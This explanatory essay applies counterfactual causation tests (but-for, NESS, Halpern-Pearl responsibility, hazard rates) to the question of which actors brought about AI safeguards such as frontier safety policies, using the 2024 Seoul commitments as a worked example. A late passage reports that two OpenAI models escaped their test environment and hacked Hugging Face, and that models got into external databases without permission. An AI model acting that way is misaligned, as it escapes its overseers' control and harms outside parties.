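# Would an AI safeguard have emerged without a given actor? Counterfactual tests and what they show

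## What does it mean to say a safeguard would not have emerged without an actor?

An AI safeguard is a practice or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Companies, governments, research groups, campaigners and individuals have claimed or received credit for safeguards now in use. Anyone who says that a summit or law "gave us" a safeguard is making a causal claim: without that summit or law, the safeguard would not exist, or would have come later or been weaker. Philosophers and statisticians call that other course of events the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so a claim about it needs some kind of test.

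Most of the claims are about four safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Pre-release testing means assessing a model's abilities and risks before the public can use it, and often includes red-teaming. A frontier safety policy, which many companies call a safety framework, is a developer's published plan for testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found thresholds in nine of twelve policies.

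The main events, in order:

- February 2019: OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 but holds back the largest version, citing possible misuse. It releases that version in November.
- 2022: DeepMind and Anthropic publish research on red-teaming language models. In November OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which it has trained to decline some requests.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after months of testing, some of it by outside experts.
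- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, beginning with internal and external red-teaming. Eight more sign in September and Apple signs in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy.
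- May 2024: At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promise the British and South Korean governments that they will publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: Twelve companies have published one.
- September 2026: Six American companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

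Several actors can claim credit for a single safeguard, frontier safety policies. METR writes that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. The UK government wrote in its press release for the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that the British and Korean governments had "secured" the promises of sixteen companies. California's legislature then required large developers to publish such policies. All of this can be true without any one of these actors having been indispensable.

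### The but-for test

English and American courts have a standard way of asking whether someone was indispensable: but for the defendant's action, would the victim have been harmed as she was? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* traces the appeal of this but-for test to something people care about in both explanation and blame, namely whether the act made a difference to how the world went. Applied to safeguards, the test counts an actor as a cause only if the safeguard would not have occurred without that actor. (It gives awkward verdicts when two causes were each enough, since neither then passes.)

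Whether a safeguard would have emerged without a given actor depends on how specifically the safeguard is described. Almost everyone involved made a difference if the safeguard is one particular framework, with its exact thresholds and month of publication, but perhaps nobody did if any published framework counts.

Statisticians express the same idea as a subtraction. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a model in which each unit of study has two potential outcomes, one if it receives a treatment and one if it receives the alternative. The unit might be a pupil, a company or a whole industry. If Y stands for whatever is being measured, then

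effect of the actor = Y(with the actor) − Y(without the actor)

Only one of the two outcomes being compared ever happens. A pupil who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. A scientist can assume that a unit behaves the same way at different times, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off to see what it controls. Or a statistician can give up on measuring the effect in a single case and compare averages across many units. Both are hard to use on AI safeguards, because more than one thing changed in the industry between 2023 and 2025, and there are at most a few dozen companies to average over.

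In practice people often fall back on comparing before with after. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, worked out what goes wrong when they do. His example was the death rate in Kosovo in 1999, following Yugoslavia's revocation of the province's autonomy. Someone who lets the 1988 death rate stand in for the rate without revocation gets the effect wrong by exactly

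Y(without the actor) − Y(before)

which is the change that would have happened anyway. This term contains the unobserved outcome too, so nobody can simply look it up and correct for it. A before-and-after comparison is safe only where there is reason to think that little would have changed.

### Fixing the question

Greenland's model requires a subject, at least two possible actions, an outcome and a time. Applying it to an AI safeguard means choosing the safeguard, the date by which it would have to emerge, the action to remove, and what replaces that action.

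The safeguard may be a published promise or a working practice, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), where eleven companies scored zero. They note that a company could be keeping a commitment without publishing any proof of it. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before anyone signed, so a practice already in place that spring could count towards a promise made in July.

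Published policies also change over time, so an actor might deserve credit for a policy's existence but for none of its later contents. Anthropic's policy, for example, had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The date matters because effects can fade. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. Suppose a company published its framework in 2025 because of a voluntary promise, and would otherwise have ignored every voluntary request until the law compelled it to publish. The promise is the reason the company had a framework in 2025, but by 2026 it would have had one anyway.

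Loose claims usually go wrong in the choice of which action to remove. If we remove only the California law, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, is still in office and can try again, and European rules and earlier voluntary promises still stand. If we remove Wiener, we have to ask whether another legislator would have carried a similar bill. If we remove all government pressure, the summits, the White House commitments and the threat of legislation all go, and only commercial, reputational and internal motives remain. These three tests can give different results. If companies act to head off legislation, removing one law might change very little, while removing all government pressure might change a lot.

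The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, held that the effect of obesity on deaths is ill defined until someone says how people would lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. The paper objects that this rule would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as obesity as causes at all. The objection seems fair up to a point, and it would be odd to forbid asking what government pressure as a whole has achieved. But government pressure could also be removed in different ways, so two people who disagree about its effect may simply have imagined different ones, and they cannot find this out until both say which.

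People most often leave unstated their assumption about what would have replaced the actor. An effect exists only relative to an alternative. In Greenland's example, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. If Anthropic had not published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, perhaps no company would have gone first. Perhaps OpenAI would have, with the Preparedness Framework it adopted later that year, or METR might have persuaded another company to. Anthropic's effect on the spread of such policies is large in the first case and could be small in the others.

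### Never, later, weaker or just the same

Once the question is specified, it has four possible answers: without the actor, the safeguard would never have appeared, would have appeared later, would have appeared in a weaker or otherwise different form, or would have appeared just as it did.

British officials who evaluate public spending use a similar scheme called additionality. The UK government's *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023) defines it as the extent to which something happens at all, on a larger scale, earlier, or in a particular area or group because of an intervention. Whatever would have happened anyway is "deadweight". The researchers examined about 100 past housing projects and found that deadweight was not a significant factor in many of them. Where it did occur, it mainly concerned the timing and type of development. Housing is very different from AI,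 and these findings rest partly on judgements about individual projects. Still, they are a reason to ask more than a yes-or-no question, which would miss the effect of an intervention that made a project go ahead two years early.

A "different form" can mean a different reach. Without the actor, a safeguard might still have spread among American companies, but no further. It might also have been stronger, for example if a voluntary promise made a binding law seem less urgent.

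In the Seoul press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected the commitments to "speed up" the creation of shared standards, which is a claim about timing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a step towards broader use of practices like the framework her company already had, which is a claim about reach. Neither said that frameworks would not exist without the commitments.

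### A worked example: the Seoul summit

"The Seoul summit gave us safety frameworks" is a stronger claim than either of those, and everyday wording makes it easy to infer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, describes the frameworks as published "following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit", which can mean after the summit or because of it. Even "after" is not quite right if the phrase is read as saying when these policies first appeared, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the summit opened. The British government allowed for this by asking companies for frameworks only "where they have not done so already".

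AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, which help make the claim more specific. Signatories agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. They also promised red-teaming, but as one of the "current best practices", so the companies and governments involved did not regard it as something Seoul was introducing.

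The claim is then that fewer of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 would have published a framework on severe risks by December 2025 if the British and Korean governments had not asked them to promise one. The date is December 2025 so that companies that missed the deadline by some months still count. The counterfactual removes only the two governments' request for a signed promise. The summit still takes place, the White House commitments stand, METR goes on promoting its idea, and legislators in California and Brussels keep to their timetables.

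Three of the sixteen companies had frameworks before the summit, and by late 2025 ten did. That count relies on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as not having published. It also excludes IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework concerned AI that runs on devices. The before-and-after difference is therefore seven, which by Greenland's formula overstates the effect by the number of companies that would have published anyway. If four would have, the request accounts for three frameworks. The total cannot be larger than seven unless the request began to have an effect before the summit. Google DeepMind published four days before the opening, so anyone who counts the preceding negotiations as part of the action might add it.

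This doesn't settle how many of the seven would have published anyway, but it turns a vague claim into a disagreement about a number between zero and seven or eight. It also excludes evidence about other questions. Several large developers published fuller frameworks in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) places those revisions at a time when American and European compliance deadlines were near. Those deadlines are a rival explanation for anyone who credits Seoul with the 2026 versions, but they largely don't affect the narrower claim that frameworks existed in 2025 because of Seoul. A count of documents also doesn't measure their quality. The December 2025 assessment found their commitments vague, and the median company scored about 18%.

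The answer is most useful to people deciding what to do next. A foundation choosing between another summit and another evaluation group needs to know the net effect of each, because the gross count for each includes frameworks that were coming anyway. A legislator deciding whether to leave a matter to voluntary promises wants to know whether such promises change what companies do. A campaign that brought a safeguard forward by a year may reasonably repeat its methods for a different safeguard, though perhaps not for one that a law will soon require. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making each commitment, what they did about it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies changed course. A statement of each company's existing plans on the day it signs would help at least as much, because it would record some of what the company meant to do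 anyway.

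## What if several causes were each enough?

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 Minnesota case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Kohn (2022) explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the other fire would have done all the damage by itself, so the railway's fire fails the but-for test. If the railway's fire was also big enough to do all the damage, the other fire fails too, and neither counts as a cause under the test. The court still treated the railway as a cause.

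People who want an AI safeguard often press for it at the same time, so more than one source of pressure may be enough to produce it. For example, developers revised their safety frameworks in 2026, when American and European deadlines were near. If either deadline alone would have led a company to make the same revision in the same month, philosophers would call this symmetric overdetermination. The term means that each cause was enough and neither has a better claim to being the cause.

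In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. If OpenAI was going to adopt its Preparedness Framework regardless, the industry would have had its first frontier safety policy in 2023 even without Anthropic. But Anthropic's policy came first, and OpenAI's was a backup that arrived too late to fill that role. The but-for test doesn't capture this difference, so under it Anthropic gets credit only for the few months' head start.

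Joint necessity causes the test no trouble. Outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, which required OpenAI to give them access and required people outside the company who knew how to test it. Take away either and the outside testing doesn't happen, so both pass. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, writes the contrast as two short equations. Let A and B be 1 if each cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let S be 1 if the outcome occurs. Then

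S = max(A, B) if either cause is enough

S = min(A, B) if both are needed

When A and B are both 1, the two equations give the same result. A record showing that two actors pushed for a safeguard and that it then arrived therefore fits both equations. Only evidence about what happens when one of the actors is missing can distinguish between the equations.

### Three pressures on one company

The but-for test can fail badly even when nobody is sure that any one cause was enough. A company might face pressure from the law, its customers and its staff to adopt a safeguard. If each pressure independently has a 0.6 chance of being enough by itself (a number made up for illustration), the chance that all three fall short is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The company therefore adopts the safeguard with probability 0.936.

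Without the law, the company doesn't adopt the safeguard if neither customers nor staff are enough to make it do so, and the probability of the safeguard drops to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The law's but-for effect is therefore 0.936 − 0.84 = 0.096. Customers and staff each have the same effect, so the three effects sum to 0.288, less than a third of the 0.936 probability with all three causes present.

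| Pressures that were enough | Probability | Which pass the but-for test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | No safeguard to explain |
| Exactly one | 0.288 | That one |
| Exactly two | 0.432 | None |
| All three | 0.216 | None |

The effects add up to the probability that exactly one pressure was enough. In the bottom two rows, which have a combined probability of 0.648, the safeguard is overdetermined, so every pressure fails the counterfactual test. If the safeguard arrived, there is a 69% chance that no single pressure was necessary.

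Assuming that the three pressures are independent probably understates the problem, because one scandal can provoke legislators, customers and staff at once. In the extreme case where the pressures always succeed or fail together, the safeguard arrives with probability 0.6, and removing any one of them doesn't change that probability.

If a safeguard needs both of two actors, adding their individual effects overstates their combined effect, the opposite of what happens when either actor is enough. If each independently has a 0.6 chance of doing its part, the safeguard arrives with probability 0.36. Removing either actor reduces that probability to zero, so each has an effect of 0.36, and the two effects sum to 0.72, twice the total. Adding individual effects is reliable only when the actors neither duplicate nor depend on one another.

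### Repairing the test

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to reach the right answer in the burned property case. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, kept the but-for idea but applied it one link at a time. For Lewis, an event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one, and a cause is any event linked to the outcome by a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The outcome need not depend directly on the first event in the chain.

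Suppose a second Californian legislator had a bill like Senate Bill 53 ready, but dropped it when Scott Wiener introduced his. The law doesn't depend on Wiener, because if he hadn't introduced his bill, the colleague would have introduced the other one. But the committee's approval of Wiener's bill depended on his introducing it, and the law depended on that approval, because the colleague had already dropped the other bill. So a chain of dependence connects Wiener, but not the colleague, to the law. One could object that if the committee hadn't approved the bill, it would have been because Wiener never introduced it, and then the colleague would have introduced the other one. Lewis answers that we shouldn't reason backwards like this. We should imagine that Wiener introduced the bill just as he did, and that it then failed in committee.

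This works only if the backup cause stops when the other one acts. OpenAI didn't stop, and published its framework after Anthropic had published. If any step between Anthropic's decision and its publication had been missing, the industry would still have got its first policy in 2023, from OpenAI, so the last link in the chain of dependence fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision in response to doubts about how the theory handled pre-emption. He had set aside symmetric overdetermination in 1973 because he had no firm opinion about which verdict would be right.

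In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright defended what lawyers now call the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the initial version, which *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) quotes, a condition was a cause if some set of existing conditions that included it was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

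For the 2026 revisions, one set of conditions that were together enough includes the American deadline, the law's coverage of the company, and the company's habit of obeying the law, but not the European deadline. Without the American deadline, the rest of the set is no longer enough, so that deadline was a cause. A second set, with the European deadline in place of the American one, shows that the European deadline was also a cause. This is surely better than concluding that neither deadline contributed to the revisions.

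The NESS test requires a condition to be necessary only within its own sufficient set, whatever other sufficient sets there may be. Wright calls this weak necessity, and calls what the but-for test requires strong necessity. To say whether a safeguard would have emerged anyway, someone needs to know whether there was another sufficient set, and the NESS test deliberately leaves that out. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, explicitly separate causation from the question of whether an injury would almost certainly have happened anyway. They treat that question as a limit on legal responsibility, which they call the "no worse off" limitation and say people often confuse with the test for causation. Most claims that an AI safeguard owes its existence to someone are claims about whether it would have emerged anyway.

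In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl write an equation for each mechanism, like the two above. They ask whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause under some contingency, meaning some change to the other facts. In *Anderson*, whether the property burns depends on the railway's fire if the other fire never starts. Allowing every contingency would count far too many things as causes, so they rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that was actually under way.

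Halpern's 2015 version simplifies the restriction, letting us hold other facts as they were but not change them. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the outcome depend on it.

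The same steps identify Anthropic as the cause. If we hold fixed the fact that OpenAI's policy was not the industry's first and take away Anthropic's, no first policy appears in 2023. The verdict seems right, but it depends on a very odd imagined world in which OpenAI publishes a policy when no other company has one, yet that policy isn't the first. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, admit that the matching contingency for Suzy, in which Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim, may be unreasonable. A foundation that wants to know what it would have lost by not supporting the first mover needs to consider a realistic world without that company, which this method is designed to avoid.

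The verdict also depends on how the modeller writes the equations. Halpern considers a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough. On the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the modeller adds a variable for "the match started a fire and there was no lightning", the facts stay the same, but lightning becomes the only cause and the match is no longer even part of one. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and that people should argue about which model is better. That is reasonable, but people who model AI safeguards may have a stake in the answer. An analyst who added a variable of this kind for staff pressure, but not for the law, would find that the law was the only cause.

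### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions answer yes or no (or "part of it"). Chockler and Halpern wanted a number. They count the smallest number of changes, k, needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on the candidate, and define its degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

A factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

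In the three-pressure example, a pressure that was enough has a degree of 1 if it was the only one, 1/2 if one other was also enough, and 1/3 if both were. This captures the feeling that credit thins out as more actors become able to do the job. Chockler and Halpern also average the degree over what the actor thought possible before acting. They call the result the degree of blame, though the arithmetic is no different for credit. For each of the three pressures it comes to

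0.6 × (0.16 × 1 + 0.48 × 1/2 + 0.36 × 1/3) = 0.312

which is more than three times the but-for effect of 0.096. A campaigner who reported the larger number as the difference the campaign had made would be badly wrong. Degrees are not shares of an outcome either: in the six-to-five election they add up to six.

Degrees of responsibility also depend on the choice of model. If the equations include only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw makes a difference only once Billy's is removed. If we add variables for which rock hit, her degree is 1, unless we exclude the case where Billy misses, which makes it 1/2 again.

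### What courts do

American courts apply the exception for redundant causes narrowly. The American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Section 26 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* makes the but-for test the standard. According to the commentary, the test still applies when there are other causes, since harm can have many necessary conditions. The test needs a supplement only when several causes were each enough to produce the harm. Garmisa (2021) reported that Massachusetts's highest court similarly uses the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

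Section 27 adds that if each of several acts would alone have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, the law regards each as a factual cause. The phrase "at the same time" excludes a backup that would have acted later. Kohn notes that few modern cases rely on the rule, perhaps because investigators can now usually tell which cause came first.

Deciding that someone caused an injury doesn't settle how much they owe. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, describes how a draft of the Restatement's part on remedies handled this, with the example of a basketball player who has five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career. A year later, just before the trial, a second event occurs that would have ended it anyway. The cyclist owes $1 million, for one year, if the second event is natural, but $5 million, for all five years, if it is a doctor's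 malpractice. Sebok can't see why the source of the second injury should matter so much. The cyclist caused the injury in both versions and made the same difference to the player's career, so something other than causation must account for the extra $4 million. The draft took no position on damages when an innocent cause and a wrongful one strike together, as may have happened in *Anderson*.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Many businesses had policies covering losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a certain distance, typically 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed its COVID-19 restrictions even without the handful of local cases. The court rejected this argument. Ministers had acted on information about all the cases in the country, so every case that had occurred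 by then was an equally effective cause of the restrictions, although none was necessary or sufficient on its own. A business therefore needed to show only one case within its policy's radius.

The court also overruled a decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged in a hurricane. The insurer had successfully argued that it need not cover losses the hotel would have suffered anyway because of damage to the surrounding city. One of the arbitrators who accepted that argument and the judge who upheld it together wrote the Supreme Court's main judgment in 2021.

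Suppose thousands of customers complain until an AI company adds a safeguard. By the court's reasoning, each complaint could be a cause, so someone who sent a single email could claim to have helped bring the safeguard about. This reasoning may suit insurance policies, where the parties need to know whether a covered event played a part, but it doesn't show what the company would have done without that email, or without a thousand of them.

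### Removing actors together

We can find out what redundant causes achieved together by removing several at once. In the three-pressure example, removing the law alone lowers the safeguard's probability by 0.096. Removing both the law and the customers leaves only the staff and lowers it by 0.336, 3.5 times as much. Removing all three lowers it by 0.936. So it can be true both that the law alone made little difference and that outside pressure, from the law and customers together, made a large one.

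A group of causes can seem to have a smaller effect when its members are tested separately. Suppose the legal pressure consists of two laws, each with about a 0.37 chance of being enough, so that together they still have a 0.6 chance. Removing either law alone lowers the safeguard's probability by only about 0.037, so the separate effects sum to 0.074, but removing both lowers it by 0.096. If the pressure were divided among more and more bills, hearings and speeches, each one's effect would approach zero.

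Degrees of responsibility also depend on how actors are grouped. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) modifies the unanimous election by giving one person control of eight of the eleven votes and another person control of three. The person with eight votes has a degree of 1 and the person with three has 1/2, whereas eleven separate voters would each have 1/6. Similarly, the degrees of responsibility for sixteen companies depend on whether they count as sixteen actors or as one industry.

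If an analyst can choose any group, any actor can be made part of one that was necessary. For example, the group made up of Anthropic and every other organization that might have published a first policy was certainly necessary for a first policy. Halpern's definition excludes some of these groups by requiring that a joint cause contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing can't together be the cause of a fire. It doesn't determine which of the remaining groups to test, and the best guide to that is probably the decision at hand. A foundation deciding whether to renew one campaign's grant should remove that campaign and leave its allies in place. A legislator wondering whether companies would regulate themselves should remove every government whose pressure could have led them to adopt the safeguard. In either case, it helps to name the group before looking at the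 result.

Seven companies published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Suppose three did so only because governments asked them for a promise, while for the other four either that request or the prospect of legislation would have been enough. Removing the request alone would mean three frameworks were lost, removing the prospect of legislation alone would mean none were, and removing both would mean all seven were. Removing one cause at a time therefore misses four of the frameworks. Dividing the credit for those four takes a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages each actor's contribution over every order in which the actors could have joined.

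## How much earlier did the actor make the safeguard arrive?

Counting frameworks on a single date, as in the Seoul example, can miss how much earlier an actor made them arrive. A company might have published its framework in February 2025 because of its promise, when it would otherwise have published that November. A December count would be the same either way, even though the promise brought the framework forward by nine months. Claims that a safeguard was inevitable also leave out timing. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, has argued that the technique was coming anyway, but that leaves open when it would have arrived without their work.

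An actor's acceleration of a safeguard is how much earlier the safeguard arrived because of that actor. Some charities estimate this for their own work. LEEP, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, ran a study of paint in Malawi and shared the results with the national standards bureau, which then committed to begin implementing regulations. In its cost-effectiveness analysis, LEEP assumed that regulation would take one year with its study and nine years without it, an acceleration of eight years. It called the nine years "a guess" because it didn't know how long it would have taken for someone else to test the paint and tell the government (LEEP, 2021).

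### The hazard

We can guess how likely the safeguard is to arrive in each period instead of guessing a single date. The hazard, h, is roughly the chance that someone adopts the safeguard in a given period if nobody has done so yet. Strictly, it is a rate, so a hazard of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of adoption within the first year.

If the hazard h stays constant, the chance that the safeguard is still missing after t years is exp(−ht), and the expected wait is 1/h years. An actor who puts the safeguard in place today therefore makes it arrive 1/h years earlier on average, which is two years if h = 0.5 per year.

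Often only the next few years matter, perhaps because a law will soon require the safeguard anyway. For a horizon of T years, we add up the chance that the safeguard would still have been missing at each moment until then:

expected time gained = (1 − exp(−hT)) / h

With h = 0.5 and T = 3, this is (1 − 0.223) / 0.5, or about 1.55 years. It is less than two years because any wait longer than three years now counts as three.

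Many actors only make it more likely that someone else will put a safeguard in place. The time gained is then the expected wait without the actor minus the expected wait with them. Doubling the hazard from 0.5 to 1 per year saves one year on average, or 0.60 years within the three-year horizon. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries* values campaigns in a similar way, estimating that doubling the speed at which poorer countries introduce lead paint bans could spare 31 to 101 million children from exposure.

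The Seoul numbers can be put in the same form. With the governments' request, seven of the thirteen signatories that had no framework before the summit published one within about 19 months, a hazard of about 0.49 a year. If four of the seven would have published in that time anyway, the hazard without the request was about 0.23, and the request gave the companies an average of 2.7 more months with a framework during the period. That gain would keep growing afterward for as long as some of the companies would still have had no framework without the request.

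The least certain part of the estimate is the hazard rate without the actor. For laws, past cases could supply a starting estimate. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) traced how more than 700 policies spread between states over seven decades. Regression models can also let the hazard rate vary with a company's circumstances. Both approaches still require a judgment about whether an AI safeguard resembles the earlier cases.

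### What changes the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the example with h = 0.5 and T = 3. The figures are illustrative, and the last column is in years of a full-strength safeguard.

| Assumption | Years gained out of three |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.55 |
| 20% chance that the safeguard never arrives | 1.84 |
| Political window closes for good after one year | 2.00 |
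| Late version is only 70% as strong | 1.99 |
| Repeal hazard of 0.2 a year | 1.25 |
| Early version is 60% as good as the late one, and blocks it | 0.35 |

A 20% chance that the safeguard would never have arrived without the actor makes little difference to the expected gain over three years. Over ten years, it raises the expected gain from 1.99 years to 3.59, and with no time limit the expected gain is infinite. Anyone who thinks "never" is possible therefore has to state a time horizon.

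If a political window closes after a year, there is a 61% chance that nobody acts in time, in which case the safeguard is missing for the full three years. But windows can reopen. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill on frontier AI in 2024, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Two years later, amid alarm about AI systems going rogue, he ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revived parts of that bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Anyone who concluded in 2024 that the window had closed permanently would have overestimated the veto's effect.

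Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, between the veto and the order. It is a good example of a safeguard that arrived late and in a weaker form. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it gave up provisions on safety and liability. So the delay was about a year for some of what campaigners wanted and longer for the rest.

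Repeal shortens the gain because the actor's advantage can now end either when someone adopts the safeguard in the world without the actor or when someone repeals it in the world with the actor. If a repealed safeguard can come back at the usual rate, the two hazards add, and 0.7 replaces 0.5 in the formula. Colorado is an extreme case. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state passed an AI Act in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the original was never implemented and that its replacement is narrower. Whoever got the 2024 law passed gained no time with that law in operation, though they may deserve some credit for the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027.

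An early safeguard can also do harm if it is poor and hard to replace. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that policymakers who act too soon risk entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. Senate Bill 53 already has gaps. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the incident triggered no duty under the law, and that OpenAI then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

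Regulators' measure of model size has also become dated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could miss capable models, since most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company called that threshold a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵. It is too early to call any of this lock-in, because legislators can still amend the law and two of the leading developers want stricter rules.

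When an early version does block a better one, whether the actor helped depends heavily on the time horizon. In the example, the early version must be at least 48% as good as the later one for the actor to have helped over three years, and at least 80% as good over ten.

### Which months did the actor gain?

A month without a safeguard costs more when the systems are more dangerous. To allow for this, we can multiply the risk in each month by the chance that the safeguard would still have been missing, and then add up the months. (The total still has to be multiplied by the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, which may be small.)

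If the risk is constant, the 1.55 years gained in the example cover 52% of the three years' risk. If the risk doubles every year, they cover only 40%, because the time an actor gains comes mostly at the beginning, before the risk has grown. The amount of risk covered is still about 2.6 times what it would be if the risk had stayed at its starting level.

AI risk has probably been rising. The best score on one index of AI capabilities grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Capability isn't the same as risk, but Ziosi also writes that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier had become serious and documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into external databases without permission. Starting to monitor models in training six months earlier would therefore have been worth more if those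 months included July 2026 than if they had fallen in 2023. An actor who brought forward a framework in 2023 could plausibly reply that the early months were useful practice, but that is a claim about making later safeguards better and needs its own evidence.

### How long do policy wins last?

The best evidence on this comes from American referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced the history of more than 800 state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900 in votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same supporters and opponents as one that wins 49.5%, so which one becomes law is largely luck. Researchers can therefore use the narrow losers to estimate what would have happened to the narrow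 winners had they lost, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

Many of the losing proposals passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but then few others did, as if a large share of them were never going to pass. This pattern wouldn't occur if each proposal had the same constant chance of passing every year. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote, so nobody gets round to repealing the winners or reviving the losers. Charity analysts have typically credited a policy win with about five extra years of the policy, but Freitas-Groff thinks the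 true average is probably at least 100.

The estimate also depends on which action we remove. Campaigners who lose one vote can try again. If nobody else would have taken up the cause, the estimated effect of a successful campaign rises to around 60 percentage points, though this requires the stronger assumption that winning matters as much on a later attempt as on the first.

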